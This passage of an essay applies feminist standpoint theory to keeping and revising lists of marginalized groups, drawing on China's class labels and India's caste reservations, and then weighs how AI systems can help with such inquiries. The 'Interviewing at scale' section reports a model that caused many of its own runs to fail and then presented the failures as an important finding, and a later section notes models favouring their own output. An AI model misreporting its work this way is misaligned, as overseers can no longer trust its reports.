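Bar On (1992) raised a version of the objection in *Marginality and epistemic privilege*, published in the same volume as Harding's essay. She asked what happens to the claim of advantage when a theory recognizes more than one center of power. Marx's claim that workers had such an advantage depended on putting the economy at the center of society, but later theorists recognized several centers, including race and gender. A person can be at the margin of one and close to another, so calling her marginal no longer settles whether she has an advantage, or on which subjects. Bar On also distrusted the claim as a source of authority, since a group that gains authority this way can use it to silence others.

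Bar On wrote about hierarchies that exist at the same time, but the argument also applies to change over time. If there are several centers, each can gain or lose importance, so a person's position can change even if she does nothing differently.

Postmodernist feminists go further. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that categories such as "woman" and "feminist" are always changing, so no standpoint can properly capture people's experiences. Standpoint theorists answer that if identities were that fluid, feminism would lose its political force and its connection to the material experience of oppression. Their answer seems right for a woman who has cleaned other people's bathrooms for forty years. But even small changes in the categories can cause problems for a list of starting points meant to last a century.

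Jacobin's *What Incels Learned From Feminism* (2025) also makes a political version of the objection. It grants that marginalized experience can produce valuable knowledge, but warns that people who claim authority from that experience often create repressive hierarchies, in both progressive and reactionary movements. Afrikaner nationalists, who made the memory of the camps part of their case for power, are an example.

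A criticism of the political theorist Nancy Hartsock suggests a partial remedy. Hartsock first argued that women's domestic work gives them a better view of society, and later extended the argument to marginalized groups in general. *the self undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025) objects that the extended argument lost its connection with material life, because many groups suffer in ways that have little to do with work. On Hartsock's original reasoning, the advantage belongs to whoever does the work. A man who has raised children alone would have it, while a woman who has always paid a nanny and a cleaner would mostly lack it.

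Conveners can use this even if they think Hartsock was right to extend her theory. Each entry on the list should record what is supposed to give the group its advantage, so that later conveners know what to check. For example, an entry should read "people who do unpaid care, at present mostly women" rather than just "women".

### Advantages that were always temporary

Milanovich accepts that hierarchies change but denies that this refutes standpoint theory. When Dorothy Smith wrote about "women's perspective" in 1974, she meant the perspective of women in the United States at that time, who faced particular expectations and divisions between public and private life. The same phrase refers to different structures today. On this account, epistemic advantage has always depended on changing social structures, so a theory that predicted a permanent advantage for any group would be mistaken.

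Milanovich adds that demographic categories only approximate social locations, and do so more closely at some times and places than others. Some locations have no demographic label. Milanovich's examples include overnight workers and bus riders in a city built for drivers. Overnight workers in Seattle and Kansas City have different employers, but they have much the same trouble with sleep and few coffee shops open at midnight. Conveners who revise a list by going through race, sex, class and disability again would miss both groups.

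This is a good defense of the theory, but if every advantage is temporary, the conveners have to keep checking which ones still exist.

Harding set out some limits of her standpoint theory in a note. The theory depends on contact between the margins and the center, which requires some social mobility. It also needs a scientific culture, in which people value objectivity, believe in progress and want to know the causes of social arrangements. A totalitarian system would be unlikely to produce standpoint theories, and a society that became totalitarian or turned against science would have less use for them. She expected that other historical changes could also limit the theory.

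So the method is weakest where a list is most likely to go wrong. A government that punishes criticism can keep an outdated list in force for decades, and the people who could correct it can't safely speak.

Very high mobility could also be a problem, though Harding does not discuss it. People need time to turn a shared irritation into an understanding of its causes, as women did with sexual harassment. If workers in a new kind of job are treated badly and the job disappears within four years, they may have moved on before they can explain what was wrong with it. Conveners in a rapidly changing society would then have to collect testimony early, while it was still confused.

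### What listening does to the advantage

Wu showed that a group can gain an advantage when others ignore its evidence and it learns from theirs. If being ignored produces the advantage, a procedure that makes people listen will shrink it, though Wu does not draw this inference from the model.

Recall the agent who is 70 percent confident that option B is better and hears that somebody tried B and succeeded. An agent who ignores the report stays at 0.70. Wu's formula allows for partial trust, and gives these results:

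| Discount on the other group's evidence | New confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 percent (ignores it) | 0.70 |
| 80 percent | 0.72 |
| 50 percent | 0.74 |
| 20 percent | 0.76 |
| None | 0.78 |

In the simulations, the marginalized group's lead in speed narrowed as the discount fell, that is, as people listened more. The lead disappears when the discount is zero, because nothing in the model then distinguishes the two groups. The lead in accuracy disappears sooner, when the discount falls from complete disregard to 80 percent.

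Wu rejects the idea of continuing to ignore people, because ignoring their testimony wrongs them and leaves the whole community worse informed. The benefit came from keeping an unpopular option under test, and conveners can get some of it by fairer means. In another chapter of the dissertation, Wu finds that a group can do better in the end if its members copy any solution that beats their own instead of always copying the best one, because more approaches stay in use. The separate panels suggested for judging answers might have a similar effect.

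Other sources of advantage would remain for a while. The advantage from experience lasts about a lifetime after the bad treatment ends, because people remember it. If a law that restricted adults ended forty years ago, everyone who lived under it as an adult is now at least 58. Incentives can change much faster. A group that has won a secure place has less reason to study the rules that used to exclude it, and may gain a reason to defend the new ones. Networks probably last longer than incentives, but they become less distinctive as members of the group find friends and jobs elsewhere.

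The double vision of someone who knows both her own world and her employers' may even increase at first. A group that has just gained entry to the world of those in power can learn much more about how they think than a group that has no contact with them. Patricia Hill Collins argued that Black women academics can understand universities especially well because they belong to them and are still treated as outsiders. The writer bell hooks described growing up in small-town Kentucky and learning to look "both from the outside in and from the inside out".

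But people in that position often hide part of themselves to fit in, and then their advantage does little for anyone else. The encyclopedia describes women scientists who kept their feminism out of the laboratory. Still, conveners should not remove a group as soon as others start listening to it. The group has lost only the advantage that came from being ignored, and its members may be about to notice more than they ever have.

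### How fast a list decays

Suppose each entry on the list has a 2 percent chance each year of no longer fitting, because the group has gained power or the hierarchy has disappeared. After *t* years, the expected share of original entries that no longer fit is 1 − 0.98^*t*. Nobody has measured the real rate, so the table also includes a slower and a faster one.

| Yearly chance of ceasing to fit | After 10 years | After 35 years | After 100 years |
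|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 2 percent | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 5 percent | 40% | 83% | 99% |

If each entry has a 2 percent chance of going out of date each year, about half of an unrevised list will be wrong after 35 years. After 300 years, a list that began with 20 entries would have only about a 5 percent chance of containing even one that still fits. By then, the first conveners' choice of groups would matter far less than how their successors had revised it.

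The table counts only entries that should be removed. Suppose a new hierarchy also appears every five years and nobody adds the group at the bottom to the list. After 35 years, about 10 of the original 20 groups still belong on the list and 7 new ones are missing, so the list covers about 10 of the 17 groups it should. After a century, it covers about 3 of 23.

Societies don't change as evenly as a constant yearly chance implies, though it simplifies the arithmetic. A war, a revolution or a new technology can make half the entries obsolete in a year, after decades of almost no change. A review held every ten years would detect such a break five years late on average.

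### Class labels in Maoist China

In August 1950 China's new Communist government issued rules for sorting rural households into landlords, rich peasants, middle peasants, poor peasants and laborers, according to how they had made their living before the Communists took power. The categories were based on a theory about who had exploited whom, and officials used them to redistribute land. Redistribution ended the hierarchy that the labels described. A family that had lived on rents in 1948 had no tenants by 1953, but it was still officially classified as a landlord family.

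Under the rules, a landlord who obeyed the law and did productive work for five years could get a new label if the local assembly and the county government agreed. Yet the labels survived for almost three decades, and children inherited them from their fathers. Jonathan Unger, who studied a Guangdong village by interviewing people who had left it for Hong Kong, compared the result to a caste system. Sons from "bad" families had trouble finding wives. By the Cultural Revolution, when a popular Red Guard slogan called the son of a reactionary a bastard, many people with landlord labels had never owned land.

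The system also failed to identify the people who now held power. Richard Kraus's *Class Conflict in Chinese Socialism* (1981) describes how the old labels persisted while a new inequality based on official rank developed. The children of revolutionary officials had one of the best labels and were close to the top of the new hierarchy.

One person who noticed was Yu Luoke, a young worker in Beijing whom universities had rejected because of his family. In an essay on family background that circulated widely in early 1967, he argued that discrimination against people like him was creating a new privileged group. The authorities executed him in 1970. In January 1979 the Party's Central Committee removed the label from nearly all remaining landlords and rich peasants and gave their children the same status as other villagers.

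The comparison has limits, since a starting list would not decide whom anyone could marry. But both the list and China's labels depend on a judgment about who was at the bottom at one moment, and acting on that judgment helps make it untrue. China had a procedure for revising the labels, but it failed because the officials who controlled it had little to gain from using it and could punish people who complained. Yu's case fits Harding's note closely. He was at the margin and caught the attention of a large public for a few weeks before the state silenced him.

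### India's lists of castes and classes

India has kept lists of disadvantaged groups under a democratic constitution with independent courts. The Scheduled Castes, mostly groups that others treated as untouchable, have reserved places in public jobs, colleges and legislatures. Only Parliament can add a caste to the list or remove one. A separate national list covers the Other Backward Classes, which have had 27 percent of central government jobs reserved for them since the early 1990s.

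The National Commission for Backward Classes Act of 1993 required the government to revise that second list every ten years, dropping classes that were no longer backward and adding new ones. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the inclusion of the Jats, a politically powerful farming community, in nine states. The judges criticized the government for relying on outdated data and noted that the national and state lists had seen many additions and hardly any removals. They also wanted officials to look beyond caste for newly emerging groups, and gave transgender people as an example.

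Groups on the list also fared very differently. In 2018 a commission led by the retired judge G. Rohini analyzed about 130,000 central government jobs and college places that had gone to the Other Backward Classes. Ten communities received about a quarter of them, while 983 communities, more than a third of those on the list, received none.

The Scheduled Castes had a similar problem, and from 1975 Punjab offered half of their reserved jobs first to two especially poor groups among them. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not divide the Scheduled Castes in this way. It reversed that ruling by six votes to one on August 1, 2024, in *State of Punjab v. Davinder Singh*. A state may now set aside part of the quota, but not all of it, for the worst-off castes if it has data showing that they are worse off. Four of the judges also wanted to exclude the most prosperous members of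 the Scheduled Castes from the quota, but the national government said within days that it would not do so.

Haryana divided its Scheduled Castes later in 2024, and Telangana and Andhra Pradesh followed in 2025. Telangana's scheme reserves 1 of the 15 percentage points in the state's Scheduled Caste quota for 15 very disadvantaged castes. These castes make up about 3 percent of the state's Scheduled Caste population and get nearly 7 percent of the quota. The population figures come from the 2011 census because India postponed the next one. The government has now scheduled it for early 2027 and plans to count every caste for the first time since 1931.

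For conveners, the most useful idea in this history is dividing an entry. Usually only some members of a group get ahead, and they are the ones with the time and contacts to speak for the rest. Removing the group would punish those left behind, while leaving the entry alone would give its place to the people who need it least. Dividing the entry avoids both mistakes but requires data on individuals and small subgroups.

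India did better than China at correcting its lists, because people who objected could sue, vote and publish. It was still slow. Punjab recognized the difference among its Scheduled Castes in 1975, and India's Supreme Court approved a remedy only 49 years later. When being on a list brings benefits, the groups on it have a reason to resist removal and to keep others off. A starting list used to allocate questions, research money and influence would create the same incentive on a smaller scale.

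### Expiry dates

Conveners could let each entry lapse after ten years unless somebody shows that its recorded reason still holds. With 20 entries and staggered dates, they would review two a year. At the 2 percent rate, about 9 percent of entries will be out of date on average if reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch only half, the figure settles at about 23 percent, so the quality of the reviews matters at least as much as their frequency.

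India shows how an expiry date can lose its force. The constitution of 1950 reserved seats in legislatures for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes for ten years. Parliament has extended the period seven times, most recently to 2030. Every extension may have been justified, but a deadline that legislators always postpone does little to test whether the reservation is still needed. Automatic removal has the opposite fault, because groups with the fewest resources are the most likely to miss a deadline.

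The conveners should therefore pay for the review themselves and make a lapse easy to undo. A group whose entry lapses could lose its reserved questions but stay in the lottery for places, so the conveners would soon study it again if they had made a mistake. The drawback is that they would have to do research continuously, some of it on groups whose situation obviously hasn't changed. Groups may also get tired of proving every ten years that they are still badly off.

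### Open challenges

Between reviews, anyone should be able to propose adding, dividing or removing an entry. Online communities of men who call themselves incels, short for "involuntarily celibate", could fill in the nomination form, for example. A challenge to an existing entry should address the recorded reason for including it. To remove the entry for migrant carers, a challenger would have to show that their visas no longer tie them to one employer. Arguing that carers get too much sympathy wouldn't count.

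Adding a group should be easier than removing one, for the same reason that nominations face a low bar. But this rule would make the list grow, as India's did. With 30 reserved questions, 20 groups would get one and a half each, while 60 would get only half a question each, and a group that badly needs a hearing might have to wait until the next round. Conveners can reserve more questions, which leaves fewer for everyone else, or make the groups take turns. Either way, the groups already on the list lose something whenever another joins, so they should not have a majority on the panel that decides which groups are listed.

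Challenges also favor people who are good at making them. A well-funded opponent could challenge the same entry every year and exhaust a small organization that has to reply. The conveners could cover the organization's costs and require new evidence for a second challenge, but that requirement would exclude a few people who were right the first time and explained themselves badly.

### Outside triggers

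Some events should start a review whatever the calendar says. They might include:

- a law that gives some people a new and lesser legal status
- the sudden disappearance of a common kind of work
- a strike or boycott by people who are not on the list
- a large movement of people out of a place or an institution
- a proposal to do something irreversible

Escapes from slavery were evidence that owners could not easily explain away. Similarly, the conveners shouldn't be able to decide that a modern trigger hasn't happened. A court, a statistics office or a body in another country could announce it.

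Triggers produce false alarms. If nine in ten are false and each takes a month to check, the conveners will spend nine months on false alarms for every real change. That is probably worthwhile if they would otherwise learn of the change five years late. Delay is a more awkward problem. If a proposal to settle another star system always starts a review, its opponents can demand another each time one ends. Allowing one full review for each irreversible proposal, and a second only if new evidence appears, would limit this.

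The list of triggers will also go out of date, because people can only write it from hierarchies they already know. A strike, for example, is a useful signal where people have jobs. If machines did the work, people at the bottom would have no labor to withhold, and the conveners would need other signals, such as people refusing to take part in the reflection.

### Watching the reflection itself

None of this works well when the conveners themselves created the hierarchy, because they also run the reviews. One remedy is to reserve a permanent place on the list for people whom the reflection's own rules hold back, such as migrants turned away by a country that is full, would-be settlers of other planets, and groups whose nominations the conveners refused. A lottery among them would choose who directs the questions for a few years. Conveners should also serve fixed terms and not move straight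 into jobs that their decisions created. Both rules have drawbacks. New conveners will repeat old mistakes, and some of the people with the permanent place will want to stop the reflection rather than improve it.

A reflection under a single authority would still have the weakness described in Harding's note. If that authority began to punish criticism, the expiry dates and challenges would go unenforced, like the five-year rule for Chinese landlords. Several independent inquiries in different countries would be safer, each with its own list and free to take testimony from people who had fled the other countries. They would duplicate a lot of work, and their lists would differ. The differences would be useful, because conveners could check any group that appeared on one list but not another.

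## What AI systems can do at each step

Conveners who followed all these rules would have to study dozens of groups a year, take testimony in every language, examine each draft question and keep revising a list that goes out of date. AI systems can now do much of this work with far less human labor. But these systems learn mainly from text people have already written, so they may reintroduce a society's shared assumptions into an inquiry meant to expose them.

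### Searching for harms nobody has listed

A starting list is most likely to miss a harm that nobody measures, such as members of group S signing consent forms they cannot read. Someone has probably mentioned the forms, perhaps in a letter to a hospital. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can read every complaint that a country's hospitals, courts and landlords received in ten years, which no human team could do. It can also translate the complaints and group them by what happened.

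The conveners then have to choose which complaints to examine, and some existing tools would select the wrong ones. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) presents a method for turning what people say they value into a constitution, a set of principles for an AI system. The method maps general statements so that similar ones lie close together, then favors those near the center as a rough proxy for consensus. If 40 of 50,000 complaints concern unreadable forms, a method like this would probably drop them. Conveners who want to find a missing column should study the small clusters far from the center. Most won't reveal one, but a person can read a few hundred in a week.

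Conveners can also ask a model to imagine harms. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four models what might go wrong with an app that lets people rent other people's personalities. On this and two similar tasks, they compared prompts meant to produce a wide range of answers. Telling a model to answer as a woman or a Black person was never necessary, and randomly invented characters usually worked at least as well. But the test compared the prompts only with each other, so it can't identify harms that all of them missed.

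Neither kind of search reaches people who leave no text behind, so conveners still need the nurses and interpreters. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 37 percent of the world's population has never used the internet.

### Interviewing at scale

The daughter who looks after her father can't get to a meeting, but she could talk to an AI interviewer at three in the morning, in her own language. Such interviews are already practical. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions a project by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which an AI system interviewed a thousand people for two hours each. That would have taken one human interviewer about a year of full-time work.

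Deciding what to follow up is harder to automate. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. The best models met 65 percent of the standards Epoch sets for its staff, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that need judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answers so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An AI interviewer that cut carers off after ten minutes could make the same mistake and report that carers have little to say about nights. Someone should read a sample of the transcripts and find out why any interviews are missing.

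Large numbers can also hide how little a small group contributed. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) collected more than 1,000 statements from Americans about how a chatbot should behave on sensitive subjects such as mental health. About ten people voted on each statement, and a model predicted everyone else's votes. The paper then breaks down the real and predicted votes together by traits such as age, religion and income. If a group makes up 3 percent of the participants, ten voters picked at random will include none of its members about 74 percent of the time. The group's results for that statement are then entirely predicted. Conveners should recruit extra members of small groups and publish the real votes separately from the predicted ones.

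### STELA and the drafting of rules

STELA, a process from Google DeepMind, is probably the closest thing in AI development to Harding's method. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) used it with four groups in the United States (women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians) to draw up rules for chatbots.

1. Specialists in hate speech listed themes for each group, such as the suggestion that Latinos are in the country illegally.
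2. A language model generated hundreds of conversations on each theme. The researchers picked six to ten for each session, choosing ones where it was unclear whether the chatbot had behaved badly.
3. The 44 participants met in eight online groups. They rated the conversations beforehand, discussed them for 90 minutes and rated them again. In the first of each community's two sessions, the moderator also asked what was missing from the themes, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the other session.
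4. The researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and specialists checked that the rules matched what people had said.

In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot answers that the user's five years in the software industry mean they are "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell. Comments like this led to a rule against assuming things about users that they haven't stated.

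Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with those that developers had written for three models: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2.

| Share of rules about | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Intellectual humility | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

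The participants cared much more than the developers about chatbots that take sides or sound too sure of themselves. But part of the difference may come from the samples. The researchers had left out the most toxic conversations to spare the participants, which gave them less reason to ask for rules against toxic language. The last row is a reason not to let the listed groups set the whole agenda, since nobody in the sessions raised human rights. Nobody raised existential risk either, which the Claude rules mention.

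STELA also shows how easily conveners keep control of the questions. Specialists chose the themes, researchers chose the conversations, and participants didn't write rules or talk to the chatbot. Participants could change the subject mainly when they were asked what was missing. Later projects have tried to let participants choose the questions. *CALMA* (2025) notes that STELA relied on predefined themes, and develops a process for working out which values to assess. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in which community members help create the data and the categories for judging answers.

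AI can also help with wording. *UnexpectedParrots* proposes giving a draft question to simulated respondents with different backgrounds, then reading the models' reasoning to check whether they all interpreted the question as the researchers intended. For example, a carer who lies awake listening for her father might answer no to "Do you work at night?" If a simulation reveals this problem, the conveners can fix the question before they ask any carers. Real carers still have to answer the question, because the simulation only tests how it is worded.

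### Simulated people

Conveners who test their questions on simulated carers may be tempted to use the simulated answers in the inquiry as well. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, designed for tasks such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic. People from different groups disagree about this, and most systems adopt the majority's view. In jury learning, the person running the system decides how many jury seats each group gets. The software fills the seats with simulated versions of people who rated earlier comments, predicts how each would rate the new one, and averages the ratings. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of the averages.

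Suppose the model predicts that women would rate a comment at 3 on a scale of harm from 0 to 4, and men at 1. A jury of six women and six men gives an average of 2, while nine women and three men give 2.5. If moderators delete anything above 2.25, only the second jury's score would get the comment deleted. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to choose juries, their choices changed 14 percent of the outcomes. The system makes it obvious that somebody has to decide whose judgment counts, which a majority vote hides. But simulated jurors don't interact, so averaging their separate predicted ratings would not reproduce the effect in Sommers's experiment, where White jurors reasoned differently because Black jurors were in the room.

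Wang and colleagues tested whether models can represent a group. They put nine questions to people from 16 identity groups, with 3,200 participants in total, and gave the same questions to four models from 2023, telling each to answer as a member of a group. They also had people outside a group answer as if they belonged to it. They expected the models' answers to resemble those of the outsiders, because online text rarely states who wrote it, and text containing the words "blind person" is often written by someone who can see.

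The researchers made 24 comparisons of answers about what it is like to belong to a group in America today, using six measures for each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The effect was weaker or absent for some other groups. When the researchers told GPT-4 to speak as a person with impaired vision and asked about immigration, it wrote about being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

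Simulated carers are especially damaging to Harding's method if they repeat what outsiders think carers would say. Conveners go to carers because people who aren't carers have mistaken ideas about care. Conveners who rely on such a simulation get their own assumptions back and will take them for confirmation.

The models also made groups look too uniform. Their training rewards the most likely text, so unusual answers tend to disappear. In 100 attempts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on a rating scale. When asked to answer as non-binary people, the models kept describing how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns, while one real participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they". Wang and colleagues tried making the output more random, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before it matched the variety of human answers. Giving a model a name typical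 of the group instead of a racial label brought its answers closer to those of Black men and women, but they still didn't fully match.

Much better models have since replaced these four, and Wang and colleagues limit their claims to models trained in the usual way on online text. But the problem remains in newer work. Some researchers now build "digital twins", models that use data about a particular person to imitate them. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reviews evidence that a simulation can get averages right while misrepresenting identity groups and understating variety. According to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), richer descriptions of people do not make models faithful to individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) warns against treating plausible language as valid evidence.

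Human reviewers may not catch these errors. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) reports that people who judged simulated behavior sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes and questioned unfamiliar ones. Developers who adjusted a simulation until it looked realistic to such judges could make it more stereotyped. The *Atlas* gives the example of a city whose simulation portrays all conservative residents as preferring paper forms, which leads planners to reduce online outreach to them.

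Even if a future model perfectly predicted carers' answers to every question they had ever been asked, conveners would still have to ask real carers to find out whether it was right about a new one, and conveners use the method to find new questions. Carers can also change their minds, refuse to take part, or complain ten years later that the conveners misunderstood them. Simulations are more useful for pilot studies or where the material would distress people. Wang and colleagues accept both uses, with precautions.

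### Summarizing disagreement

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Participants write down their opinions on an issue. One language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and another predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. The participants criticize the best draft, and the system revises it. The original British study compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that slightly more than 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements, and that these took account of dissent as well as the majority's view.

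That lead is modest, and it measures what people liked, which may differ from what is true or useful. In the dispute about night care, both sides might endorse the statement that carers deserve fair pay and disabled people deserve control over their lives, but this wouldn't settle who gets up at three in the morning. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system also doesn't inform anyone. It therefore wouldn't produce the carer's diary or the employer's budget.

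*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that, instead of seeking consensus, AI mediators could also help a group prepare for a vote or a negotiation by clarifying what its members disagree about. Conveners could ask the mediator to describe the remaining conflict in terms that the carer and her employer both accept as accurate. In Polis, an older tool, participants vote on each other's statements, and the software groups people who vote alike, so everyone can see where the groups differ.

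Moral graphs keep more of people's reasons. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a process in which a chatbot interviews people about a hard case and turns what they care about into short "values cards". Participants then say whether one card is wiser than another in that situation, and each judgment becomes a link in the graph. In a trial, 500 Americans discussed three divisive cases, including advice to someone considering an abortion. About 89 percent thought the final graph was fair. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated them as experts.

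The participants recognized the value of experience without a starting list, which is encouraging for Harding and for anyone worried about circularity. But the process worked where most people could follow the reasons. If most participants see an unread consent form as ordinary paperwork, they may not consider a card about it wiser than the others. The process also improved answers only about the three cases the researchers had chosen.

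Most of these tools still require people to read, write and come back to the discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the main limit and explores AI representatives that deliberate for the people they represent. With a representative, the daughter could take part while washing her father. But it could argue only from what she had already worked out, and people can form new ideas by talking to each other, as women did when they arrived at the concept of sexual harassment. She would do better with a system that reads the discussion for her, tells her what has changed and asks what she thinks.

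### When the models agree

Conveners could also ask a model to list the assumptions behind their drafts. If a draft defines work as whatever an employer pays for, a current model can point out that feminists have criticized this definition for decades. A model should be good at finding assumptions that somebody has criticized in print. It is likely to be much worse at finding those that nobody has written about, even though these are the most important to find.

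As a precaution, conveners can ask ten models instead of one to review the draft, but the value of the ten reviews depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If the conveners treat unanimous approval as ten independent reviews, they are relying on weak objectivity again, with models in place of laboratories.

AI models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave models a multiple-choice test. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of questions and 71 on another. Almost every pair agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Models from the same developer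 agreed more, as did more accurate models, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of three models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If *n* forecasters make errors of the same average size, and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, then averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

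n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The table shows what this means for people, using a correlation of 0.2, and for models.

| Forecasters | People (r = 0.2) | Models (r = 0.77) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

On these figures, a hundred models provide less information than two independent forecasters, and three people provide more than any number of models. People also share errors, so even a very large crowd provides no more information than five independent forecasters.

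*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also cautions that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two models may choose the same one because the question is misleading rather than because their training was similar. Either way, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. A model with different training may help if the cause is similar training, but only a better question will help if the question is misleading.

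All these tests had correct answers. Most moral questions have no answer that everyone accepts, so shared moral assumptions will be harder to detect, and there is no obvious reason to expect fewer of them.

Models may also be poor judges of their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce this preference and sometimes increased it. A model that has drafted a question about care should therefore not decide whether its question is better than a carer's less fluent one.

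Conveners can make better use of several models by looking at where the models disagree. In the Colombian test, at least one model gave the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. On about 14 percent of the questions, at least one model was right but the group's vote was wrong. If nine models approve a draft and one objects, a person should read the objection.

### Developers as conveners

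A company that decides how a model behaves influences every inquiry that uses the model to interview people, draft questions or summarize answers. Harding's strong reflexivity therefore applies to the company too. The conveners should ask who chose the company's starting questions.

In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an AI system should be helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these criteria because the list was "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what they wanted. *Desired behaviors* calls this justification circular, and notes that OpenAI and DeepMind then adopted similar criteria with minor changes. Models from different companies can end up with the same assumptions in this way.

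Anthropic adapted existing documents, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for Claude's 2023 constitution. *Community Models*, from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes how CIP and Anthropic also collected principles that year from a representative sample of about a thousand Americans and trained a version of Claude on them. Participants voted on statements through Polis and could add their own. A sample of that size has roughly a 37 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population, so it is a poor way to hear from small groups such as live-in carers on tied visas. CIP has since developed a process that lets any community write principles for an open model, which is much closer to what Harding recommends.

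Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026, after asking outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments. The experts may have noticed some of the company's assumptions, but Claude is less likely to have done so because Anthropic had trained it on many of them.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, bases it on five values: being faithful to what people intend, avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users make their choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the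 new version philosophically similar to the old one. The main documented input from the public came in 2025, after OpenAI had already chosen the questions the Spec addressed. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and revised some of the Spec where they disagreed with it.

The Spec's definition of care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, so a model that helps a disabled man plan his week should also consider the sleep of the daughter who cares for him. But under the Spec, models should also follow relevant social norms. If the norm is that families handle night care by themselves, a model that follows it will leave the care she provides at night out of the plan, as the allowance form did.

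*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) counts 26 organizations whose guidance encourages developers to give affected communities a say in design, but finds that practice doesn't match the guidance. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes the public-input projects as the clearest existing ways for public deliberation to influence how models behave, but argues that they should go beyond ranking risks and address how communities with different ideas of a good life can become authors of the models that serve them.

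Conveners can't rewrite a company's constitution, but they can avoid depending on one company by using models that follow different rules, including open models that a listed group has helped to train. Their examiners can test each model before it interviews anyone. Conveners should also ask developers to publish the principles they considered and rejected, as the conveners do with their own rejected questions.

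### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using AI systems to search, translate, suggest and check, while people decide what to ask and what to believe. This is close to what MacAskill wanted in 2018.

| Step | AI systems | People | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding groups | Search records for small, unusual clusters of complaints | Visit those who leave no records, and decide who goes on the list | Every new group already had a website |
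| Interviewing | Ask questions at any hour, translate and transcribe | Choose what to follow up, and talk to anyone who prefers a person | Interviews no longer change the questions |
| Drafting | Suggest wordings and look for misreadings | Members of the listed groups choose, rewrite or reject | Members always accept the machine's version |
| Examining | List published criticisms and report where models disagree | Examiners look hardest at drafts that every model approved | Nobody catches the planted faults |
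| Judging | Check sources and sums, and describe the conflict | Answer challenges and decide | People don't recognize their own view in the summary |
| Revising | Watch for new laws, strikes and movements of people | Decide whether to change the list | Reviews begin only after complaints |

Speed could undermine this arrangement even if every system works well. A model can analyze a thousand interviews and propose fifty questions overnight, but the carers may need months to discuss the questions and discover that none is quite right. In Tanzania, people in poverty at first accepted whatever the professors said, and they might accept confidently worded questions from a model just as readily. If AI shortens a long reflection to a few years, the conveners should base the timetable on how long the listed groups need.

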